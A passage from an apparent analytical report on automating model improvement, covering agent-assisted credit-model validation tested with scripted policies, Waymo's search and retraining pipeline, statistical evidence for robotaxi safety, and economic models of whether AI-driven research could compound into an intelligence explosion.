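Software could also take over some of the validation work. Ahmadi Achachlouei points out that comparing agent-assisted validation with manual work overstates the agent's contribution, because a bank that brings in an agent usually also digitizes its records and adds fixed tests, which would catch many errors without an agent. The study proposes comparing current practice, an automated workflow with no language model, and the same workflow with one agent task added. The agent gets credit for detection only when it finds a fault that the workflow without it missed.

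To test this scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of the one-feature scorecard and planted five faults among them. In one version, the top bin's weight is +0.7 instead of −0.4. The applicant using 90% of the limit then gets a PD of 7.2% and a score of 561, so the lender accepts someone it should have refused. The workflow tests 40 inputs and catches this error. It also catches two faults at the boundary between bins but misses the other two. In one, the developer claims that the model is well calibrated although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20. In the other, the developer hasn't tested whether a feature based on applicants' districts affects some groups more than others.

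The study used five scripted "policies", fixed sets of responses that imitate good and bad validators. It did not test any language-model agent.

| Scripted policy | Cases judged correctly | All faults found | Faults the workflow missed | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the workflow's findings | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates everything | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
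| Reports harmless differences | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms from 14 harmless differences |
| Trusts the developer | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses 3 of 3 false claims |

The four flawed policies score equally well on the usual measures, shown in the first two columns of results. Each appears to find three faults, which is most of them, but the workflow had already found all three. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a calibration check for each group of borrowers to the workflow, the policy that only repeats the workflow's findings rose to five correct cases and four faults, though the policy itself had not changed.

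An agent might still save time by explaining faults or drafting reports. The study sets a minimum number of hours that it must save per validation:

h⋆ = (C/N + c) / r

Suppose introducing the agent has a fixed cost of $100,000, each validation costs an extra $100, and staff cost $150 an hour. To break even, the agent has to save about 67 hours per validation if there are 10 validations, but only 14 hours if there are 50. Large banks, which run more validations, are therefore much more likely to benefit.

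Most banks could not easily assemble enough cases to show that an agent is safe. An agent that makes no serious mistakes in 12 independent cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 independent cases without a serious mistake. The planned pilot has only 12 families of cases, so it can show whether the method is practical but not whether an agent is safe.

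Earlier versions of the scoring software passed all their own checks despite nine flaws, including one that left missing answers out of the failure rate. Ahmadi Achachlouei found the flaws in AI-assisted reviews, not through an independent audit.

### Explaining refusals and unequal effects

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision or tell them they can ask for those reasons. With a scorecard, the lender can name the features that lowered the applicant's score the most. For boosted trees, developers often use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. CredWise's SHAP rankings of the most important features were almost identical in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. This shows that the rankings are stable, but it doesn't show whether the reasons given to any one applicant are right.

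Automated feature search makes credit decisions harder to explain. Li and colleagues present FM Agent's ability to find features that are "non-intuitive to human analysts" as an advantage, but a lender that used such a feature would have to explain it to the people it refused. The OCC's framework scores systems partly on whether their outputs are traceable enough for refusal notices.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

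A model that is more accurate on average can still leave some borrowers worse off. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models of default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated market, the switch also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups. This happened mainly because the new models could relate features to default more flexibly, rather than because they could infer a borrower's race. Removing features correlated with race would therefore not solve the whole problem. If many lenders used the same model, its errors could also lead to the same people being denied credit at all of them.

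A lender can set limits on the errors in each group and have the search discard any model that exceeds them. This is difficult in the United States, where lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending and so must estimate it. Small groups also provide little data. In a group with 20 expected defaults, chance alone can easily produce 16 or 25. A check would catch the 45 defaults in Ahmadi Achachlouei's example, but it would probably miss a model that underestimated a small group's risk by a fifth.

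## Autonomous driving

A robotaxi company learns of a crash within seconds, whereas a lender may wait 18 months to see whether a borrower defaults. But fatal crashes are so rare that a company can run its cars for years without learning whether they have fewer than human drivers do. Automation therefore helps more with improving a driving model than with showing that the model is safe.

### Waymo's searches in 2019

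Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, used architecture search in 2019 to design networks that interpret lidar scans. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and the networks label each point in a scan as part of an object such as a car, pedestrian or tree. Larger networks usually make fewer mistakes but take longer to run. Most of the networks in Waymo's cars ran in under 10 milliseconds, in which time a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 13 centimetres.

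Waymo's *AutoML* describes two searches. The first combined building blocks that Google researchers had already found by searching on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. After trying hundreds of combinations and repeating the search for two lane-detection tasks, Waymo put three new networks into its cars. The second search looked for entirely new architectures. Fully training one candidate took several days, so the team designed a smaller version of the task on which training took hours. They tried several versions before finding one whose best architectures also did well on the full task.

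The second search covered more than 10,000 architectures in two weeks. Without the smaller task, it would have taken over a year. Some of the resulting networks were 20–30% faster than the earlier ones and just as accurate. Others had an error rate 8–10% lower at the same speed. Waymo did not report whether these gains made the cars drive better.

Waymo also worked with DeepMind to apply population-based training, which changes a model's settings while it trains, to a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They aimed to reduce false alarms while still finding over 99% of the pedestrians. Ordinary training can't pursue that aim directly, but population-based training can, because it only needs a score for ranking the models. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) reports 24% fewer false alarms than with hand-tuned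 training, using half the training time and computing. Scoring every model every 15 minutes required hundreds of machines. The team had models compete only within small groups to protect those that start slowly.

Waymo has since moved from many specialized networks to a few large ones. Its *Behind the Innovation*, from October 2024, introduced a "foundation model" that combines the company's driving data with the general knowledge of a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The large "teacher" versions are too slow for a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" versions to imitate them, which is another way to balance accuracy against delay. Waymo hasn't said in its recent posts whether it still uses architecture search or population-based training, though either could help tune the new models.

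### From a driving mistake to a new release

Most of the automation that Waymo now describes concerns data. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) and *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describe what happens after one of its cars, for example, brakes too sharply when another vehicle cuts across three lanes.

1. A model that Waymo calls the Critic goes through the fleet's driving logs, which grow by millions of miles a week, and flags the event. Riders and local residents also report problems.
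2. Software extracts the relevant recordings, and other models label what they contain.
3. Software generates better ways to handle the event, such as braking earlier and more gently, to use as training examples.
4. Waymo retrains the driving model.
5. The new model drives in simulation, where the Critic checks that it has stopped making the mistake.
6. Waymo releases the model once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

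The simulation has to be "closed-loop", meaning that other road users react to what the car does. In a replay of the recording, the car behind would keep moving as it did on the day, even if the new model braked much harder. In a closed loop, the simulated driver behind brakes too, or fails to brake in time. Waymo also uses the simulator for reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the driving model's actions. A newer simulator, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, generates camera and lidar images of events that its cars have rarely or never met. In one example, it starts from a real drive and continues with a vehicle coming the wrong way.

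Most driving is uneventful, so more miles don't necessarily make a better model. In *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), the head of the company's machine-learning platform lists two of its main challenges: finding the most valuable data and shortening the time between new driving and a retrained model.

Waymo argues that without a discerning Critic, the driving model would be "grading its own homework", but the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they may share blind spots. If the foundation model is poor at recognizing children partly hidden by parked cars, the driving model may not slow down for them, the simulator may not depict them realistically, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Reports from riders and residents offer some protection because they don't depend on the model. Waymo's cars also have a separate AI system that checks each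 planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it.

Waabi, which develops driving models that turn sensor data directly into steering, puts more emphasis than Waymo on showing that its simulator is realistic. It compares how its software drives on real roads and in simulation, a test that gave a realism score of 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi designed the test itself, but Waymo has published no comparable score and claims only that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date.

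Engineers at Waymo still work on the most complex cases, and experts help decide whether to release a model. People also have to decide what counts as good driving. Waymo tunes the Critic to assess driving for safety, obedience to traffic laws, smooth turns and comfortable braking, and these goals can conflict. A car that waits for a larger gap in traffic is probably safer, but it delays its passengers and the drivers behind.

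### Agents that explore driving-system designs

Waymo's improvement cycle mostly belongs to the first level of automation, in which software retrains a model on new data. It goes further than ordinary retraining because the software also finds and creates much of the data. However, Waymo's August 2026 account doesn't describe research agents that rewrite the driving model's code or architecture.

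*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on a much narrower design problem. The agents chose the computer settings for a simulated robotaxi but never changed its driving software. They could select from 1 to 28 processor cores, five clock speeds and two lidar rates, which gives 280 combinations.

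After each simulated trip, one language model checked a picture of the route to confirm that the car had arrived, and another looked for bottlenecks in the timing data. A third used their findings to propose the next settings. With 4 cores at 1.2 GHz, for example, the trip took 1,248 seconds because the software couldn't keep up. The agent recommended 16 cores at 1.8 GHz.

The goal was to find designs on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other design beats on both trip time and hardware cost. In 15 attempts the agents found six, while a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates its better designs, found none until its 20th attempt. Fifteen attempts is a very short run for a genetic algorithm, so this comparison favours the agents. The test also used a single route in perfect weather and traffic, and Shih and colleagues could find the right answers by trying all 280 combinations.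 They present it as a proof of concept. It shows that agents can read the results of a driving simulation and act on them, which would also be useful for redesigning a driving model.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

If agents did redesign driving models, the company would still have to show that each new model was safe. Suppose that fatalities occur independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, the cars must cover enough miles without a fatality that this chance falls to 5%:

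e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

For a rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have a similar rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014.

A single fatality raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Cars that are safer than people can still fail the test. If their true fatality rate is half the human rate, they have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a fatality. At a tenth of the human rate, they have a 74% chance.

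By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety page. That is almost the 275 million miles required, but it doesn't amount to passing the test, because the page combines deaths with serious injuries and the driving model changed many times along the way. Strictly speaking, each new version would need its own 275 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the fleet's total at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the fleet drove about 100 million in the following six months. At that pace, testing one version would take the whole fleet more than 16 months. A company that releases new versions more often than that has to assume that each is at least as safe as the last, and support the assumption with other evidence.

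### Ways to need fewer miles

In simulation, developers can concentrate on dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes 118 selected test cases of 15 seconds each, less than half an hour of driving in total. The method weights each case and converts the passes and failures into an estimated accident rate.

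The accuracy of that estimate depends on which cases are chosen and how realistic the test is. People drive about 90 million miles per fatality, so a simulator could be accurate in almost every situation and still be wrong about the rare ones that lead to deaths. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that developers should first have to prove that their simulators are realistic. Waymo, which itself relies heavily on simulation, says that driving without a human in the car reveals situations that simulations may oversimplify.

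Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner because they are far more common. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 350 times the fatality rate. A fleet could show that it beats this benchmark by driving about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

Injury rates are evidence about fatalities only if injuries and deaths fall together, and driverless cars don't crash in the same way as people. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from all US operators between 2021 and 2024. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on the definitions used. Crashes during turns across another vehicle's path were also less common, though this result depends more on the language model having classified the crashes correctly. A ratio of injuries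 to deaths taken from human crashes may therefore be wrong for robotaxis. It could also miss rare failures that human drivers seldom commit, such as a Cruise robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Injury counts have another weakness: many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so they have no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Jang estimates that this accounts for some 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in how often a crash injures someone, and that part of the difference isn't evidence of better driving.

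A robotaxi company can compare its cars' crash rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, for whom there are billions of miles of data. The main objection is that companies report crashes that people don't. Drivers in the United States fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi operators have had to report even scrapes. Waymo raises its injury benchmark to allow for this, but without the correction its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The benchmarks also include drunk and tired drivers, so a car can beat them without being safer than a sober, attentive person.

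### What the crash comparisons show

Studies with different data all find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers published two peer-reviewed comparisons, one covering 7.1 million miles and the other 56.7 million. The second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims instead of crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) released an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger), as a preprint in July 2026.

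| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers, first study | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer claims for injury, 88% fewer for property damage |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes, 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo's safety page | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

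The reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The studies aren't fully independent, since they cover the same fleet and rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Differences in vehicle age and safety features don't explain much of the gap either. When Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo only with recent human-driven models with modern safety features, the reductions were still 90% and 86%.

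Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence of a large reduction, but with so few crashes, one or two more would noticeably change the estimated size of the reduction.

Teoh and colleagues read the reports of all 736 crashes in their sample and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police, which left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the 68% reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The judgement about reporting matters more, because the reduction would have been only 36% if twice as many of the crashes had been serious enough to report.

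The results also varied between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the cars had driven few miles there. The smaller reduction in San Francisco may be partly because the human figures cover the whole urban area, while robotaxis drive more in its busy parts. Waymo adjusts its own benchmarks for where its cars drive.

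Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. These comparisons exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results may not hold on rural highways or in cities new to the fleet.

### The dispute over end-to-end learning

Several of Waymo's rivals believe they can achieve safe driving sooner with end-to-end learning, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among them. Tesla also relies on cameras alone, without lidar or radar.

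Supporters of this approach argue that engineers no longer have to decide what information one part of the system passes to the next. If a pedestrian-detection module outputs only a box around a person, the planning module can't take into account that the person is looking at a phone. A single network can learn to use such cues wherever they help. Performance can also improve with more data and larger models, as it has for language models, and supporters expect the network to reason about unfamiliar situations as people do. If they are right, newer companies won't need to repeat Waymo's 15 years of development.

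Waymo's own history partly supports them. It gave up its many specialized modules because they became impossible to maintain, and it now prefers to let data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what matters. It even trains its foundation model end to end, in the sense that it uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust every part of the network.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about which other components to keep alongside the network. Waymo's model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which the simulator, the Critic and the onboard safety check all use. The company considers lidar, radar and detailed maps essential too. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car can't start again after a mistake. He said Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems, but they did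 not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation.

Waymo has not published the results of those trials, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour the company with the most driverless miles. Waymo's safety record shows that its approach works, but not that every part is necessary. Its rivals' claims are even harder to check, because no other US operator publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

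End-to-end learning could make capable driving models faster to build, but the 275-million-mile calculation still applies, and the other kinds of evidence may become harder to gather. When a car run by a single network fails to stop, engineers may see only that it didn't brake. If the car uses explicit object lists, they can check whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and planned badly, and then test that part on thousands of similar cases.

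## Conditions under which improvement compounds

A language model can help build its successor, unlike a video ranker or a driving model. Whether that accelerates progress depends on how much the better model helps and how quickly good ideas run out. Economists compare these effects using economic models they first built to study technological growth.

### Research effort and efficiency

These models rely on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers and its output rises by 0.5%, the elasticity of output with respect to bakers is 0.5. In symbols, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is

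ε(Y, X) = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X

For a power function Y = X^a, the elasticity is always a.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new algorithm lets a laboratory train an equally capable model with half the compute, A doubles. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. The model is

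dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β is 0.7, for example, doubling A makes dA/dt only 23% larger, so A's percentage growth rate falls by 38%.

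Growth slows when the number of researchers is fixed. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have kept growing steadily only by putting more and more effort into research.

### The core feedback loop

AI research differs from crop research because its product can help with further research. Higher efficiency produces a more capable model from the same training compute, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the added effort raises efficiency further. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability (C) by 2%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of efficiency improvement (dA/dt) by 0.25%. The strength of the loop is then 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

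The total elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency also includes the direct effect from the Jones model:

E = ε(dA/dt, A) + ε(dA/dt, C) × ε(C, A)

With β at 0.7, the direct effect is 0.3, and with the loop's strength at 0.5, E is 0.8. If the loop's strength were 0.9, E would be 1.2.

The growth rate of efficiency, A, is dA/dt divided by A. A 1% rise in A raises the numerator by E% and the denominator by 1%, so acceleration is self-sustaining only if E is greater than 1. When E is constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1). After a tenfold rise in efficiency, the growth rate falls to 0.63 of its starting value if E is 0.8, and rises to 1.58 times that value if E is 1.2.

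The table below shows how long each tenfold rise would take if efficiency were tripling every year at the start.

| Total elasticity | First tenfold rise | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 months | 51 months | 80 months |
| 1.0 | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| 1.2 | 20 months | 13 months | 8 months |

The time to the first tenfold rise gives little indication of how much later times will differ. The first rise takes only a year longer at 0.8 than at 1.2, but the third takes ten times as long.

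### An estimate of the loop's present strength

To connect the model to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers into one measure of research effort, R. They keep compute fixed, which leaves out the slower loop in which better models earn money for more chips. The condition E > 1 then becomes

return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

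The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. This figure already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be growing about threefold a year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

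They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If C is the exponential of the index, the elasticity of C with respect to compute is about 6.5. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as compute. The condition is then 1 × ε(R, C) × 6.5 > 1, so ε(R, C) must be more than 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

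The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later company survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over the 16 points, this uplift is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. With that figure, the product of the three terms is 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

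The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their uplift, and labour is only one input to research. Salaries have made up roughly a third of the cost of training frontier models. If research budgets have the same split and each input counts in proportion to its cost, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per index point.

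But an average may understate the effect of the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all of the fourfold uplift had come with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added more than 15%.

Earlier work on the trade-off between training and running models provides a check that doesn't depend on surveys. It implies that one more index point is worth as much to a laboratory as running 15–30% more copies of the model. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending spent on running AI. Even at 30%, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share.

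### What happens with other growth rates

Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, one study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates 1.5-fold growth a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. For all training stages combined, another study estimates 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates tenfold. The table applies the formula to different growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues published only the second row.

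| Efficiency growth per year | Growth in research inputs per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% | No |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% | Yes |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.43 | 11% | No |

With Ho's estimate and the same research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7% and the conclusion reverses. Any efficiency growth above about sevenfold a year would be enough to reverse it. But the reversal also depends on the fourfold uplift. In a METR survey, technical workers reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold uplift over 16 points gives only about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every row.

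Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold because it means the same progress took more effort. If laboratories had to increase their effort fivefold, not threefold, to get a tenfold gain in efficiency, then each increase in effort achieved less, and the effort that AI adds will achieve less too.

Inputs may well be growing more than threefold a year. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. If this accounted for 5% of research spending while all other inputs tripled each year, total inputs would have been growing about 4.5-fold a year. With tenfold efficiency growth, the threshold would then be about 10%, just above the estimated gain. Cunningham and colleagues chose threefold input growth partly because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before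 this surge. Combining their input growth with Ho's 2026 estimate therefore mixes two periods, which makes acceleration look more likely.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Historical returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked a simpler question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025): what would happen if AI systems did all the research? Nobody then needs to estimate how much AI helps human researchers. The amount of research labour is the compute available to run AI, K, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so L = K × A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, substitutes this into the Jones model and gets

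dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The total elasticity is now 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 whenever λ/β is greater than 1. That ratio is again the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If it is greater than 1, each doubling of research more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows even as the AI workforce grows, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also explains.

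Eth and Davidson estimated a return of between 1 and 4 by comparing how quickly software in different fields became more efficient with how quickly research inputs grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists this range alongside earlier and later estimates, including one for computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024), one for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden (2025), and two by Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025).

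| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

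Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Ho and Whitfill attribute experts' disagreement to flawed data and models and argue that only experiments can settle it.

One weakness is that the result depends on what researchers count as an input. Tadepalli counts only laboratory staff, whose numbers grew about 2.4-fold a year, and gets a return of 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute and use threefold growth, which would give a return of 0.84 on the same efficiency data. Laboratories hired people and bought chips at the same time, so counting only people attributes to them progress that came partly from the chips.

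### Why full automation may not bring acceleration

Progress slows even under full automation if the return to research is below 1. For example, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7 give a return of 0.71 and a total elasticity of 0.8. Doubling cumulative research then raises efficiency by only 64%, so the AI workforce also grows by 64%. The next doubling takes longer because it needs twice as much research as the last.

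Automation could still bring a burst of progress, because it may add a lot of labour at once. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year and automation suddenly quadruples research effort. With λ at 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast. Growth then slows, but efficiency rises 32-fold before growth returns to its old rate. This takes 2.3 years, compared with 3.2 years at a steady tripling.

During those 2.3 years, the laboratory's progress would look like an intelligence explosion to anyone who saw only that it had become much faster. Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't show that the feedback loop is self-amplifying, because it can also come from more money, more compute or harder work by people. A loop that has only just become self-amplifying may also be too weak to see in the trend. To tell the difference, laboratories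 would have to measure how much each generation of models adds to research productivity and how much harder the next improvement has become.

### How acceleration could begin before full automation

Under the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, improvement compounds if each gain in capability adds enough to research effort, whatever share of the research AI does. Tadepalli works out what this condition requires when AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest.

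In Tadepalli's model, tasks are complements, so doing more of one task only partly makes up for neglecting another. Self-sustaining acceleration requires two conditions.

1. Efficiency, here the amount of research that a unit of compute does on automated tasks, must grow faster than research inputs have grown.
2. The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough.

If only the second condition holds, AI can do more and more kinds of task, but a fixed amount of compute has to cover them all. If only the first holds, AI labour becomes abundant while research waits for the people doing the remaining tasks. With human labour L, automated share α and a measure σ of how easily tasks substitute for one another, research can never exceed

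L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most about six times what human researchers could achieve alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. The limit keeps rising as the human share of tasks shrinks, so research can accelerate without that share ever reaching zero.

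The return for the first condition is 1.07, as in the table above. For the second, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software. If longer tasks become rarer at the rate found in METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

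The 60% figure comes from only 96 test tasks, and real research may include many more long projects. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range for task lengths, each doubling would automate about 30% of the remaining work. The return would then be about 1.4, still above the threshold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in published studies. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, so it is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on how the ranges were chosen.

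Most of the uncertainty about efficiency is in its growth rate. One estimate, based on the prices of open models at a fixed score on science questions, is about 3.2-fold a year. Another, which includes only improvements that help models of every size, is about 9% a year. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

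The model also leaves out some important possibilities. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker on that task, and it doesn't include experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if researchers and experimental compute are strong complements, AI labour alone can't keep progress accelerating.

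Tadepalli's results seem more favourable to acceleration than those of Cunningham and colleagues, but both can be right. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, when people were still doing most of the research. Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth is heading once AI does nearly all the tasks. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself now could become self-sustaining later simply because AI does a larger share of the work.

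### The speed and length of an acceleration

If the total elasticity stayed at 1.2, each tenfold rise in the earlier table would take 37% less time than the one before. These times would add up to about four and a half years, by which point efficiency would be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and the more useful question is when the model stops being realistic.

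One limit is the time each cycle of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The standard equations treat every gain in efficiency as immediately available for research, but a laboratory first has to build, train and test a new model. At an elasticity of 1.2, the seventh tenfold rise would take less than six weeks. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time also shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. If dA/dt = A × log A, for example, the growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date.

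Burtsev puts a number on the effect of this delay. He defines a reproduction number for improvements, which works like the one for infectious diseases:

reproduction number = χa / σ

In this formula, a is the potential gain in research productivity from a more capable model, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. When the formula's value is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. If the value is 1.2 and a generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 20% per generation, or 44% a year. Adding researchers or compute can't raise that annual limit unless it also shortens the time between generations.

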